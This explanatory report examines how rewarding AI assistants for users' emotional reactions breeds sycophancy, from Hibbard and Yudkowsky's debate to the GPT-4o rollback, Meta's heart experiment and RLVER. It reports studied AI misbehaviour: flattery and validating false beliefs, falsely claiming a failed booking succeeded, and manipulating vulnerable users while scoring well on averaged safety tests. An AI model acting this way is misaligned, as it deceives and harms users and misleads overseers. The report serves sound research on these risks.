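Users reward more than an attractive style. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' typed reactions and tested it on a benchmark where such a style can distract from the correct answer. On the hardest questions, the larger version chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. They suggest that people complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The result supports the method in Case D more than the one in Case A, because the reactions were typed.

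### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training machines on human happiness. He argued that nobody could control a highly intelligent machine with laws, because laws are ambiguous and the machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more intelligent machines, to reward them when people were happy and penalise them when people were unhappy.

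Hibbard's proposal is emotion-based training on a much larger scale. He saw some of the dangers and warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He thought the machine should value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He suggested rewarding predicted health and wealth as well as happiness.

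Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful enough machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

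Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that a powerful machine could easily tell a human smile from a tiny molecular smiley face, but might still count both as smiles. Training photographs fit many possible definitions of a smile, and people have never had to decide whether most of the strange cases such a machine could create would qualify.

Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the machine defines a smile exactly as Hibbard did. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles. In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that it would then be too late to correct the machine, because the vast number of artificial smiles would far outweigh people's frowns.

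Hibbard revised the proposal twice. In the 2004 version, people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture things that resembled agreement. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard made long-term life satisfaction the goal and wanted machines to give it much more weight than immediate pleasure.

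Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition, at least in familiar cases. Current AI models can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But this ability doesn't change what the training rewards, so Yudkowsky's second objection still holds, and a mild version of it applies to ordinary assistants. An assistant can't force anyone to smile, but it can flatter them into smiling, and a more accurate recogniser would not prevent this because the smile is real.

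The claim that correction would come too late is much less convincing for a chatbot, which its developer can withdraw.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user shows the assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. Users like both a flattering reply and a candid one, but the flattering reply earns a higher average reaction score, 0.8 compared with 0.5.

The previous example of an assistant that learned to praise questions used a formula for the odds of two replies. The general version is:

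trained probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the two replies are equally likely at first and β is 0.1, training multiplies the flattering reply's weight by e^8 and the candid one's by e^5. Their ratio is then e^3, or about 20 to 1, so the trained assistant flatters the user about 95% of the time.

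The starting point and the penalty both matter:

| Flattering replies before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95% | 73% |
| 10% | 69% | 23% |
| 1% | 17% | 3% |

These figures assume that training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty, which real training only approximates.

The formula doesn't account for whether a reply is true or useful, so an AI that has only become more flattering can appear to have improved. In the first example, the average reaction rises from 0.65 to about 0.79, so a developer who measured success by users' reactions would record an improvement of about a fifth.

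### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company completed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

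One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

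Testing also failed to catch the problem. OpenAI first gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive responses. The user trials measured ratings, preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval.

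This is important evidence because it involves a real product with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The users' ratings were also deliberate, and training on facial reactions might reward pleasing answers even more, because a person can wince at a painful truth and still give it a thumbs-up after thinking about it. No study appears to have compared the two signals in this way.

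### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart emojis is better evidence of cause and effect, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts and assigned users at random. A heart is also closer to emotion than a thumbs-up, though users still chose to send it.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, but the replies didn't become noticeably longer. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what people want.

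The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of the chatbot's replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight on hearts and to 2.8% with the higher weight. In some conversations, the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

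Rewarding long conversations would probably have taught the opposite habit. Companies that use emotional signals therefore need to know when people give each signal, as well as whether it is positive.

Han and colleagues describe the method as maintaining helpfulness and safety, but in their detailed results, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Safety scores also declined. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. So the 28% increase in hearts shows that the chatbot became more pleasing, but not that its answers improved.

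### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether training on approval could cause more serious harm. The researchers started with a small Meta model that already had safety training, then repeatedly retrained it using positive or negative feedback from other language models that played the users.

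In one scenario, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave worse feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. With a real customer, a camera might record a smile at the false confirmation well before the customer learned at the airport that there was no booking.

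In another scenario, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them and others for giving sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. It recognised them from background information that the researchers had written to suggest the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

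Tests that average over all users can easily miss such behaviour. If the chatbot gave harmful advice to every susceptible user and nobody else, 98% of users would still receive good advice. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

These experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a commercial product. Every user was simulated, the clues to vulnerability were unusually clear, and the feedback resembled ratings rather than emotions. However, an assistant that receives live video or audio might detect clues that a text-only chatbot can't, such as a lonely person's tone of voice.

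### Warmth and accuracy

Emotional rewards may make a chatbot's tone friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone is harmless. They rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

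The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Both kinds of model made more mistakes when users stated a false belief, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with it.

The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct replies. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate, so the extra errors probably came from warmth and not from retraining in general. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but that explained only a small part of the difference in accuracy.

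Standard tests would not have detected most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Meta's results suggest that rewarding positive reactions can make a chatbot warmer, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't reward the models for users' reactions, so their experiment tests only the second step. An experiment that rewarded a chatbot for users' emotional reactions and then measured its accuracy with sad users would test both steps.

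The effect would be especially harmful in emotional support. If sad users react well to agreement, the reward reinforces agreement in the conversations where the warm models made the most additional errors.

### Emotional reliance

People can also come to rely on a pleasing assistant too much. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. Voice appeared to have some advantages over text at first, but they faded among heavy users.

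The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial compared ways of talking to an assistant, so it also didn't test the effects of different training methods.

A better test for emotion-based training would randomly assign people to an assistant trained with emotional rewards or to the same assistant trained without them. After a few months, researchers could measure loneliness, dependence and contact with friends. Meta's trial used this kind of random assignment but measured heart reactions rather than these outcomes.

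### What emotion rewards have improved

The largest measured gain comes from RLVER, in which Tencent trained a small model to comfort simulated users. Wang and colleagues report that the share of conversations ending with the simulated user at the top of the emotion scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending near the bottom fell from 76% to 9%.

The model kept most of its other abilities. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6, while its programming score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model became more likely to agree with false beliefs, which Ibrahim and colleagues found can happen even when models keep such scores.

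It is hard to say whether the trained model became better or only more pleasing, because emotional support is partly meant to make people feel better. The model praised users more and expressed much deeper empathy, but it rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues regard this as a move away from shallow solutions. Another explanation is that the model learned to give sympathy because the simulated users preferred it.

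One comparison supports the second explanation. The version that wrote out its reasoning before each reply earned the highest emotion scores, but another language model judged that the version without written reasoning improved more at suggesting practical solutions. The assistant that best comforts someone who has just lost a job may therefore not be the most useful to them.

Making the simulated users harder to please didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with users who accepted fewer of its approaches and revealed less about their feelings, it scored lower, even when similarly difficult users did the testing. They think the model received too little positive feedback to discover what worked.

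The results for LUSTER, the booking system, are more encouraging. Emotional rewards helped it slightly when combined with a reward for completing the task, but made it worse when used alone. This suggests that emotional reactions work best as a supplement to a measure of success.

### Asking people later

A developer could wait before asking users what they think. The man in Case A might rate the explanation a week later, once he knows whether the tax office accepted his return. Hibbard's 2005 proposal is an early version of this idea. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but the announcement didn't include any results.

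When feedback is delayed, it is harder to tell which answer led to it. If a user receives 200 answers in a month and then gives one rating, most of those answers had little effect on the rating. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a service, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

A short delay may not prevent manipulation either. In another of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, users asked whether to try something harmful, made a decision and then continued the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better feedback, so the chatbot learned to push people towards the harmful choice. The researchers admit the scenario was unrealistic, but it illustrates why the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear.

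One possible compromise is to collect considered ratings from a small group of people and train software to predict those ratings from immediate reactions. If people who frown at a difficult explanation later rate it highly, the software could learn to treat that kind of frown as a good sign. Chang and colleagues did something similar with mouse and eye movements, but their participants gave ratings at the time rather than later. Nobody appears to have tested the approach with facial expressions and delayed ratings.

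### Accuracy rewards and limits on weight

Meta tested two remedies together: it combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and it tried different weights. With the lower weight on hearts, helpfulness fell much less and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

The business-plan example shows why the two remedies need each other. Suppose the total reward is the accuracy reward plus the reaction score multiplied by a weight. As before, the two replies start out equally likely, β is 0.1 and the flattering reply has a 0.3 advantage in reaction score. Its final share is:

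| Weight on reactions | Accuracy reward favours the candid reply by 0.2 | Accuracy reward is the same for both |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 57% |
| 0 | 12% | 50% |

A low weight works well when the accuracy reward can detect the flaw in the business plan. When it can't, flattery still increases, only more slowly. This is likely to happen with questions of taste or personal advice, which often have no correct answer to check against. A developer could set the weight to zero for those conversations, but emotional reactions might be most informative there.

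Han and colleagues suggest, but leave for future work, a stricter arrangement in which a reply can earn credit for hearts only if it already scores highly for helpfulness. A false but charming reply would then get no credit for the hearts it received. This would depend on the helpfulness score, which a confident or friendly style can itself raise.

Another option is to correct the feedback, but this can have side effects. Correcting complaints about proper refusals made Peng and colleagues' smaller reward model much better at preferring a refusal to an unsafe answer. But on harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%. A model trained with this reward model could therefore refuse too often.

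Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. This is especially worrying because a developer could mistake the better scores for a safer product. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some scenarios the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

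### Using reactions to find failures

A developer could also keep reactions out of the reward and use them only to decide which answers to examine. If many people frown at the second step of a tax explanation, a tax expert could read that step. The expert might find an error, an unnecessary technical term, or a correct explanation of a difficult rule. Only the first two need changing. The developer could then test whether people complete their returns more accurately with the new version.

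If an expert reviews the answers that made people frown, instead of the assistant training on the frowns directly, pleasing someone no longer changes the model automatically. The data can also be less precise, because a false alarm wastes some of the expert's time but doesn't affect the assistant's training. Searching only for frowns would miss flattery, so the expert should also check some of the answers that people liked most.

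The separation can disappear if the company uses the same reactions to choose which model to release. A company that trains ten versions and always releases the one that earns the most smiles is still selecting for smiles. Han and colleagues propose blocking any new version that their heart predictor rates as less pleasing to users, alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the predictor alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

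After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials with users look good. A similar rule would suit emotional data. Developers could investigate a rise in frowns, but they couldn't use a rise in smiles to overrule an expert who thought the answers had become worse. No published trial appears to have compared this approach with using the same reactions as a reward.
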